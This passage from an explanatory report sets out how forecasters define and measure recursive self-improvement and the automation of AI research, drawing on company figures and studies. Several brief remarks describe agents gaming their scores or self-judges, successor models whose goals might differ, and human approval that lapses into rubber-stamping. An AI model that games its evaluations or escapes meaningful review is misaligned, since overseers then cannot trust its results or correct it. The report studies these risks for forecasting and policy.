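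The loop could also fail to meet the question's terms in other ways. Thousands of agents running on several different models may not be "a single AI system". A model that has read every published paper on AI has seen many possible improvements, even if nobody gave it a list. If the company keeps the work secret, nobody independent can verify it.

### "Weakly general AI" and its four tests

Metaculus's question on the first "weakly general" AI system uses four named tests. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the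 screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

Each named test has a score or a winner, which seems ideal for a resolver, but the question also requires one unified system to pass all four. That system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem and report its progress in the game. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every test except the game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited a different model for each test, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. A later model might well pass all the tests its predecessors passed, but somebody would have to run them on it.

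The Loebner Prize, the source for judging the Turing test requirement, has not run since 2019, so Metaculus's staff had to use transcripts of past contests to work out what its silver medal would have required. Forecasters also noticed that a judge could easily expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developers forbid. The chatbot would then fail because of company rules, however well it could converse.

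The SAT requirement specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020, so later changes to the exam don't matter. But the system must also have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies seldom publish the contents of their training data, so a resolver can't count the exams as a clairvoyant could, and a strict resolver might have to reject every leading model.

People also misjudged which test would take longest to pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. By Mollick's count, a model had passed it and only the game remained. One trader in the "weak AGI" market had bet on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. When that market opened, Metaculus forecasters expected the milestone on October 18, 2025, so someone who read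 the resolution criteria closely could do better than someone who only followed AI progress. The resolution date is therefore weak evidence of when AI became general, since an old video game may be the last test passed simply because no company has much reason to train a general model on it.

### Rewriting the three-cycle question

The question on improvement cycles is the closest of the three to the subject of the dispute, and it has the weakest rules. The table shows a line-by-line rewrite of the question. The proposed resolver is METR, which measures time horizons and would have to agree to the role. The substitute is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

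| Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "a single AI system" | One AI model and its tools, listed in writing before the first cycle. Any number of copies of the model may work together. |
| Changes to "training, architecture, or inference pipeline" | In each cycle, the system trains a new version of the model, which then carries out the next cycle. No version may use more computing power per task than the first. |
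| No "improvement menus" | Nobody gives the system a list of possible changes. It may read any research published before the first cycle. |
| "no human intervention between them" | People may repair hardware and may approve, refuse or stop a training run. They may not suggest or edit a change. If they refuse a run, the count returns to zero. |
| "≥5% on standardized benchmark" | METR writes 1,000 AI research tasks and keeps them private. The first version solves between 20% and 60% of them, and each new version solves at least 5 percentage points more than the last. |
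| "Independently verified" | METR receives a log of everything people told the system, runs the tests and publishes a yes or no. If METR can't, the UK AI Security Institute does. If neither can, the question is void. |
| No rule for late evidence | The third cycle must end by December 31, 2028, and the verdict must appear by June 30, 2029. If no company applies, the answer is no. |

The calculator loop no longer qualifies, because the model has to train a new version of itself and can't gain by using more computing power on each task. With 1,000 tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance would now rarely produce one five-point gain, let alone three in a row. The limits on the starting score leave room for all three gains.

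The company whose agents did nearly all the work can now pass if people only approve the training runs. OpenAI's way of working would still fail because people there choose which ideas to pursue. Allowing that choice would also let in a lot of ordinary AI-assisted research, and a resolver would then have to judge how much the people had contributed. The rewritten question avoids that judgment but excludes some important cases.

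Wording the question to get a clear answer has drawbacks. A system that invented a much better way to reason would be disqualified if the new method needed more computing power per task. A system that only trained for longer on more data could qualify, unless the question also limited training. Three cycles count the same whether they take three weeks or two years, although the speed may be what worries people most. Writing 1,000 private research tasks would also be expensive, and METR has struggled to find enough long tasks for its own measurements.

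The rule that companies must apply causes the largest loss. A company with a working loop might prefer to keep it secret, or might not want to give its logs to an outside body. The official answer in 2029 would then be "No" even if such a loop existed, so a skeptic who cited that answer as evidence would first have to show that a company had applied.

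## What counts as "self", "improvement" and "recursive"

The rewritten question about improvement cycles treated a model and its tools as one system, required every cycle to train a new model, and asked for three cycles. These were choices about what the words mean, and other people would choose differently. In *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, an online essayist takes the term to mean only compounding improvement, so human language and culture qualify, and recursive self-improvement began thousands of years ago. *RSI for AI*, a newsletter post, reserves the term for a system that can devise, build, test and deploy improvements, and then repeat the process, without a person in the loop. No company has yet announced such a system.

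In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Heusser (2026) accuses AI companies of subtly changing the term's definition. He traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a paper from about 2002. According to Salvaggio, Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI" whose first improvements would set off explosive growth. A company that uses the term for agents helping its engineers is using it more loosely than that, but the wording allows both uses because "recursive", "self" and "improvement" can each mean several things.

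### Self

A company can copy a model, enlarge it or have it train a different one, and people disagree about which of the results is still the same "self". Under the narrowest definition, the improver and the improved must be the same model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this the hard sense. The AI changes more than the values of its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and becomes more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. An example would be GPT-5 converting itself to a different design without losing anything stored in its weights. The post's author suspects this kind of improvement may be impossible with neural networks. In the easy sense, AIs replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AIs, for example if GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch.

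One commenter didn't see how a new version of an AI differed from a successor. Another described a case in between, in which an AI adds new parameters to a network, all set to zero, and then trains it. At first the enlarged network gives the same answers as the old one. Training changes it little by little, with no obvious step at which it becomes a different model.

The post's author thinks the distinction matters for safety because an AI that modifies itself creates no successor that might have different goals. An AI that trains a successor does run that risk, as people do, so it has a reason to help them solve the problem first. But the hard sense assumes unchanged goals by definition, so someone would still have to check whether a real modification had left them unchanged.

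The choice of what counts as "self" also affects safety rules. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which opposed letting any AI system copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Read narrowly, the statement would allow a model to train a different, more dangerous model, because the first model would not have improved itself.

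Accepting any model in the same family would close that gap, but companies decide what to call their models. OpenAI could train a model from scratch and give it the family name, or sell a modified GPT-5 under a new name. A company could therefore avoid a milestone by renaming a product.

The loosest definition of "self" covers a whole company, including its staff, models and computers. Under this definition, any AI company that uses its products to build the next ones counts as self-improving. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends this kind of arrangement but calls it "co-improvement", and reserves "self-improving" for AI that does its research without people.

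For Salvaggio, whether a system improves itself depends on where one draws the boundary around it. Every improvement loop uses an automatic signal, such as a test score, in place of a person's judgment of what is better. Something has to produce that signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. If people still do either job, they belong inside the boundary, and "self" is a misleading name for what is improving.

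Salvaggio also doubts that a self made only of machines would keep improving. Agents that are copies of one model share the same training, so he expects them to converge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes an experiment in which models from three providers criticized their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, but one verification step in the third round was enough to make the amount of change rise again. This supports Salvaggio's view for loops that have no contact with the outside world. But an agent that trains a model and measures the result learns something from the experiment, even if all the agents it works with are copies of itself.

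### Improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu sort 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behavior while in use. In 340, it improves the model itself through training, in 318 the evaluator that decides what counts as better, and in 139 the research process. The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

The smallest kind of improvement is a better output. A model that rereads and corrects its draft is itself unchanged, so it begins the next task no better than before. The gain may also be superficial. When researchers tested nine models on literary translation, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful.

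Improvements to the tools around a model last longer. These tools, often called the harness, include the model's prompts, its memory and the software that lets it act. An agent can rewrite them without changing its weights. So far agents haven't always done this well. On the SkillsBench benchmark, instructions written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by models made no measurable difference. Chen, Wang and Qu warn against crediting the model with gains that come from better software around it.

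Improvements to a model's weights stay with the model wherever it is used. One common way to improve the weights is to train the model on its own correct solutions. The gains can be large, but they aren't always stable. In one set of coding experiments, a model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though tests could check every answer.

A better research method could make every later project more productive, so it comes closest to what Good described. Better weights don't automatically produce a better method. Chen, Wang and Qu describe training pipelines that preserved what a model had learned from one campaign to the next but accumulated no knowledge of how to run a campaign. The researchers who diagnosed this problem called it "scientific amnesia".

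The survey's second axis is who checks the improvement. A person may review each change. In most of the work, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

Chen, Wang and Qu call recursive self-improvement "open-ended" only when a system changes its own standard of improvement as well as itself. When a fixed outside evaluator decides what is better, they call it bounded self-refinement, and nearly all the papers study this kind. People who worry about self-improvement have good reason to distrust the word "bounded", because it would still apply if agents took over all of a company's research and trained ever stronger models against a fixed set of outside tests.

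The survey is also better evidence about published research than about the companies, because outsiders can see only what the companies publish about their own loops. One person classified the papers, mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts.

### Recursive

Recursive improvement takes at least two steps, in which model A builds a better model B and B then builds a better model C. A single improvement isn't recursive, however large it is. Even two steps may not be enough, because most people who use the word "recursive" also expect B to be better than A at building the next model.

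Rising test scores alone can't show whether an agent has become better at improving models. Suppose one agent raises a model's score from 40 to 45, and an improved version of the agent then raises it from 45 to 48. If the improved agent could raise the original model's score from 40 to 49 on the same budget as the first agent, it is the better improver, with a gain of nine points against five. It gained only three points in the second round because the easy improvements had already been made.

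Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this comparison a swap test and looked for it in 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 ran the whole loop at least twice more and checked the results, so many of the reported gains could be due to luck.

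The scores can also be misleading. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers on a hidden test stayed the same.

A stricter reading of "recursive" requires each turn to make the next one easier, so that the improver's gains grow. Showing this would take at least three improvers in a row, because there must be two gains to compare. The conditions under which such growth could continue are a separate milestone. In the mathematical model from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time it takes to go once around the loop rapidly shrinks toward zero.

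Some definitions don't require growth. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) applies the term to the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. By that definition, a loop without people would count even if it gained less on every turn. A loop that needed a person's approval would not count, just as it didn't under the original three-cycle question. Whether such a loop should count is a dispute about "self", although *RSI for AI* presents it as a dispute about "recursive" and calls any loop that needs a person "human-directed acceleration".

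### Four hard cases

**Self-play in Go.** In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The player and its opponent were the same program, the improvement was in its weights, and the process repeated many times. Yet it improved only at Go. The rules of the game determined who won, and people had written the learning method, which stayed the same throughout. The improver arguably did get better, since a stronger player produces better games to learn from, but AlphaGo Zero could not have designed a better learning method.

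Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve writes programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them. AlphaEvolve has found faster code for matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the work of training a model, as well as better data-center scheduling and simpler chip circuits. Chen, Wang and Qu call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. "Compounding" may be too strong. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, so its gains would compound if a Gemini model trained with the faster code made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement. Cheaper training doesn't guarantee that. Google could, for example, keep the savings instead of spending them on a better model.

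**A coding agent that writes its own code.** A commenter on the LessWrong post mentioned people who regard Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an early and partial case because it writes most of the code that goes into improving it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, does this more directly by changing its own code, testing each version on coding benchmarks and keeping an archive of the results. Such an agent could meet the wording of the hard sense, although the post's author clearly meant something much more difficult. If the agent rewrites its tools so that it needs less computing power, it has changed something other than its weights and kept everything the model knows.

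The closest published example of a model training a different successor is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stage of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no person in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard with a score of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. At one point its internal measure kept reaching new highs while its outside score did not change, and it stopped relying on that measure. But people had set the objective and the range of changes it could try. For the process to be recursive, the newly trained model would also have to take over the research.

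| Case | Hard sense | Easy sense | Open-ended sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go | No, only the weights change | No, people designed the learning method | No, the rules of Go are fixed |
| AlphaEvolve | No, it improves other software and hardware | No, it doesn't replace the researchers | No, the scoring is fixed |
| Coding agent that writes its own code | Yes, if read literally | Partly | Only if it also changes its own tests |
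| Model that trains a different successor | No, the successor is a different model | Yes, if it replaces the researchers | Only if it also changes what counts as better |

None of the four cases clearly meets every definition. The "hard" sense can also be easier to meet than the "easy" one, because an agent could meet it by working on its own tools for an afternoon, while the "easy" sense requires the agent to replace a company's research staff.

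Where the line should go also depends on its purpose. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, wants to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify the configurations that need stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations is sensible, because the same model may be harmless with a person approving each change and dangerous without one. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* gives a broader description, referring to systems "capable of self-modification and improvement". That would include a coding agent that edits its own tools, and it could include a model that has never been allowed to modify itself but is capable of doing so.

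In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball used the term for a trend, the automation of research at the leading companies. He expected their effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By November he was writing about the terminology itself, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun. By that point, people would be less and less involved, and progress would be speeding up in a way likely to continue. This describes a real change, but two people could disagree by a year about when it happened.

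### Not there yet, but starting

Chen, Wang and Qu summarize the five stages described in Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI building itself. In the first, people write all the code. In the second, chatbots help them. In the third, agents write code on their own, and in the fourth, they delegate work to other agents. In the fifth, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents design and train their successors. Anthropic placed the present at the fourth stage, with people still choosing which problems mattered, so full recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

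In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote him calling this recursive self-improvement and saying "it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic".

The two statements are compatible because they describe different things. The June essay sketched three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency compounds while people keep setting the direction, or full recursive self-improvement arrives. The dynamic Amodei describes could already be under way in the second, which Chen, Wang and Qu say arguably describes what the leading companies do now. Amodei also claims less by saying "starting" than he would by saying "closing the loop".

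The difference is partly in wording, but Anthropic's work had also changed over the summer. The company reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request. People still supervised that work, corrected it and approved the results. The loop was still open in September by the June definition, and on November 30 AISI still described people as setting the direction.

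The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the June claim requires finding out whether people still choose the problems and design the models. Amodei's claim is about speed and its cause. METR's finding that AI assistance probably explained most of Anthropic's acceleration supports it, even though people were still directing the research. If two people had bet in June on whether recursive self-improvement would start at Anthropic by the end of 2026, without saying which sense they meant, both could now claim to have won.

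## Milestones for how much of AI research is automated

Two people betting on recursive self-improvement should first agree on whether they mean that AI does more of the research work or that the work goes faster. AI companies publish several figures for how much of the work AI does, such as its share of the code and the hours that agents run. These figures can all rise while people are still essential, so some forecasters prefer to ask what would happen if the people left.

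### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines three milestones using a removal test, which measures how much output a field would lose without its people. In farming, for example, tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase harvests, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. The same has always been true of every other major industry.

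A field reaches adequacy when machines could first keep producing something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the machines would first reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

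The table uses invented figures for a company whose people and AI together make 100 units of research progress a month.

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Adequacy | 30 | 2 | 98% | 70% |
| Parity | 20 | 25 | 75% | 80% |
| Supremacy | 5 | 110 | None (a gain of 10%) | 95% |

Before adequacy, output would fall by 60% without AI and by 100% without people, so the two losses add up to 160%. People could make 40 of the 100 units by themselves, but the other 60 take both people and AI, so they count toward both losses. The losses add up to exactly 100% only if people and AI would make the same total separately as they do together. A company that would lose 60% of its progress without AI therefore can't conclude that AI does 60% of its research. By that reasoning, tractors would do more than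 90% of farming, although they can't farm without people.

In January 2026 Cotra had used a single milestone, the full automation of AI research. She would count it as reached if dismissing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. By April she placed a system that met this milestone somewhat beyond parity. She had always called the 25% arbitrary, but she thinks a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that.

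The 25% rule can also count research as fully automated when the AI adds very little. Suppose a company has so little computing power that extra researchers, human or AI, hardly help. Its people and AI together produce 100 units of progress, but the people alone would produce 90 and the AI alone 80. Dismissing the staff would slow progress by only 20%, so the company's research would count as fully automated. Yet switching off the AI would slow progress by only 10%, so the company would not have reached parity. Anyone who adopts the 25% rule should probably require parity as well.

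### Why nobody will run the test

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy without anyone being able to tell. No company would hand its research to AI when AI could barely do it, and in the invented example that would mean giving up 98 units out of 100. In April she thought agents were still below adequacy and, without people, would get stuck and halt progress within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it, since tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

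Her two guesses cover different lengths of time, but the removal test needs a fixed one. Agents might do well for a month on ideas people had left behind and then run out, or they might flounder for six months before finding something. Someone would also have to specify whether the company may spend the saved salaries on more computing power, and whether the staff may prepare a handover before they go. The test would also be dangerous, because a company would have to leave its most capable agents to develop new models with no researchers watching, which is the situation many people want a milestone to warn them about.

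Smaller versions are more realistic. A company could leave one project to its agents for a month, much as researchers let A-Evolve-Training run one stage of a model's training for several weeks. But this wouldn't show whether agents could run a whole company, which has to divide its computers among many projects and cancel the bad ones. An outage of the company's own models would give a rough idea of the effect of losing AI instead of people, although people can cope with a day without AI far more easily than a year.

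In practice a resolver would have to judge from indirect evidence. METR looked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, it found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". This suggests that Anthropic was well short of full automation. It doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached adequacy, which requires only that agents make some progress by themselves. METR also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

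### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, applies a similar idea to programming alone. Its Automated Coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to parity for one kind of work, except that it depends on the company's preference, which can reflect wages and labor law as well as output.

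A reader of the group's blog objected that no company faces this choice, and that even imagining both options wouldn't settle a dispute because either might ruin the company. The reader also couldn't tell where the milestone falls in the wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that had already dismissed them because they weren't worth their pay. The group conceded these weaknesses, asked for a better idea, and said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

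Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, use the same definition but disagree about what would satisfy it. Both express the requirement as the length of task that an AI must complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate is a task that would take a skilled person one year, and Lifland's is 125 years. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's in their forecasting model delays the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by 14 months. Lifland thinks they disagree partly about how reliable the AI must be and partly about how to count time on tasks that many people do in parallel.

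Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its engineers. One advantage is that the company's accountants already know both numbers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the tenth who used it most were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. But OpenAI calculated them at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. Prices also change quickly. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI is becoming 13 times cheaper each year, so a company could give AI ten times as much work the next year and still spend less.

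### Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's 26%

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much AI contributes. It rates work as people do it now, so using the scale doesn't require imagining a hypothetical such as a layoff. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it occasionally helps, for example with looking something up. At 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks under close direction and a person puts them together. At 4 ("leads"), AI does most of the task while a person supervises and approves. At 5, AI works with little or no human involvement.

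Anthropic's 26% figure for August is the share of its research and development work at level 4. In February, Claude had led less than 1%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. More than 90% of the work reached level 3 or higher, and none reached level 5.

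The measure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is hard to dismiss, but three of its features would worry someone who had bet on it.

The share of work that Claude leads depends heavily on where graders draw the line between levels 3 and 4. If Claude leads 26% of the work and more than 90% is at level 3 or higher, then more than 64% is at level 3, one step below. A grader with a slightly looser idea of "close direction" could move a large part of that work up a level, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. A bet on the index should therefore fix the grading model and its instructions, or have people grade a sample. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would help.

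AI's share of tasks can also rise through new work, without AI replacing anyone. Suppose a company does 100 tasks a week and AI leads 10 of them. AI then makes it easy to do 22 small cleanup jobs that nobody had bothered with, and leads all of them. Its share rises from 10% to 26% (32 of 122 tasks), while people still do the same 90 tasks. Weighting tasks by the hours they used to take would reduce this effect, but someone would have to estimate the hours for work that nobody used to do.

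The difference between levels 4 and 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Bodkin and colleagues point out that at level 4 a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. If a person approves everything without reading it, the work is formally at level 4 but close to level 5 in practice. Another company might keep careful human approval for safety long after its agents could manage without it. Its work would stay at level 4 even if it would go just as well without the people, so the scale can't replace the removal test.

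A company might not need to reach level 5 on every task. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo summarizing key findings, which AI systems might skip if they can communicate in other ways. It also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research, in which case a list of human tasks wouldn't cover that progress.

### What a share of code shows

Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. This high share shows that AI writes code good enough for the companies to use. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by June 2026.

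Claude's share of Anthropic's code doesn't show that people write less code than they used to. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code that quarter, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times as much per engineer as in 2024. The real figure is probably lower, because Claude's share was above 80% and some staff had nearly stopped writing code themselves. One employee hadn't written any for about five months. Still, the two published numbers are consistent with people writing as much code as before and Claude adding to it.

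Some of the added code is useful work that people would never have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Other additions may have very little value. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because it lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort.

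Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered how work other than coding limits how much code researchers merge. As with Amdahl's law, if that work takes half of their time and every project needs a fixed amount of it, even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and merge only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that this model is wrong. People may be using faster coding to save time on other work, for example by building an idea to see if it works instead of debating it. They may also be producing code that contributes little. Only the first would speed up research, but counting lines of code doesn't distinguish the two.

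Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged research to have become significantly faster but not twice as fast, even though Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged code. The share of code AI writes is therefore more useful for ruling out automation than for confirming it. Few people would say AI had automated a company's research if it wrote a tenth of the code, but if it wrote 80% or 95%, they would need to know what work people were still doing before they could decide.

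### An experiment in which people set only the problem

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak supervisors, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and Claude agents did nearly everything else. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel.

The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while the two human researchers closed 23%. In a hypothetical case where the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, the researchers would have brought the strong model to 64.6% without those answers, and the agents would have brought it to 79.4%.

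Two people working 40 hours each for a week make 80 hours, against 800 for the agents, and nobody knows what the people would have achieved with ten times as long. But the agents' computing cost only about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours. The poor transfer to full-scale models is a more serious weakness. Agents that can check their score repeatedly may find methods that work better on the test than on the underlying problem.

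Whether this counts as automation depends on whether the task includes deciding what to study. Given a problem and a scoring rule, the agents beat the people without human help, which looks like supremacy on a very small scale, but they would never have started if they had needed to choose the problem themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most tests of AI research share this limit because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. The claim in its title is based on two case studies of more open-ended work.

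A more recent example from Anthropic belongs in the same category. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed in November, co-founder Tom Brown said that moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, "with basically no human intervention". This is a major piece of engineering and a strong candidate for level 5 on Epoch AI's scale. But people had chosen the goal, and it is fairly easy to check whether Claude runs on the chips.

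A skeptic who thinks choosing the problem is the important part should say so before the next such result, and describe a choice that would count. For example, agents might pick ten projects from a company's backlog while its researchers pick another ten. Both sets would get the same budget, and outside judges would compare the results a year later.

### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

OpenAI has set two dated goals, the research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. When the first was due, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had graded itself, and pointed out how much the definition's qualifiers matter: the tasks are well defined, directed by a person, and last days, not months.

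Much of the published evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. This ratio measures running time, though Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that it can sound like three additional researchers. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for eight hours and three fail, that counts as four agent-workdays.

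OpenAI's success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose between January and July, for both easier and harder tasks. But the announcement explicitly states only one intervention rate, for tasks of four to eight hours. That is a day's work at most, while an intern is supposed to handle tasks that take a few days.

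OpenAI acknowledged that agents still needed significant steering and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures. Since the definition of the intern includes human direction, a company could build one while still below adequacy. A skeptic who bet that OpenAI would miss the date has a reason to dispute the grading, but one who said only that agents couldn't replace researchers hasn't been proved wrong.

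The 2028 goal is more ambitious, and its description may already have changed. In 2025 Altman and Pachocki spoke of a fully autonomous researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". A system that depends on its supervisors for ideas could meet the later description but not the earlier one. OpenAI may have lowered the goal, or it may intend to keep people in charge of a system that could work alone.

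OpenAI could remove the doubt now by recording what the supervisors do. For this milestone, the researcher is autonomous if they only approve or stop projects, but not if they keep suggesting what to try next. The company already counts interventions, so it would mainly need to sort them by kind. Its figures on which phases of research agents work on wouldn't be enough, because they measure how much text agents produce. An agent can write thousands of lines of code for a project that another agent cancels in one sentence.

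## Milestones for how much faster AI progresses

A company could hand most of its research to agents and still improve its models no faster than before, for example if the agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. People who care mainly about speed therefore prefer a milestone that measures it. The usual one is the acceleration factor, the current rate of progress in AI capabilities divided by a baseline rate. If models used to gain 15 points a year on some index and now gain 30, the factor is 2.

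To measure how much faster AI is progressing, somebody first has to choose an index of progress and a baseline period. A milestone for AI improving itself also needs a rule for how much of the speed-up to credit to AI and how much to more computing power, staff or data.

### Points, doublings and effective compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the formula behind a similar index for mathematics. A model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because Epoch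 AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, it can compare models that took different tests.

A bet on faster AI progress could have gone either way by April 2026, depending on which measure it named. Epoch AI checked four measures and found that progress had sped up on three: ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon. On these, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had continued at its old pace on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at submitting working code for WeirdML and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused their training on. The other three measures consist mostly of easily checked work in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results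 from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The choice of units also affects whether progress appears to speed up. Suppose the time horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight in successive years. The yearly gain doubles each time if measured in hours, but stays constant if measured in doublings. Forecasters usually count doublings, which amounts to taking the logarithm. An index like ECI has no natural unit such as hours, so a ten-point gain near the top may not mean the same as one near the bottom.

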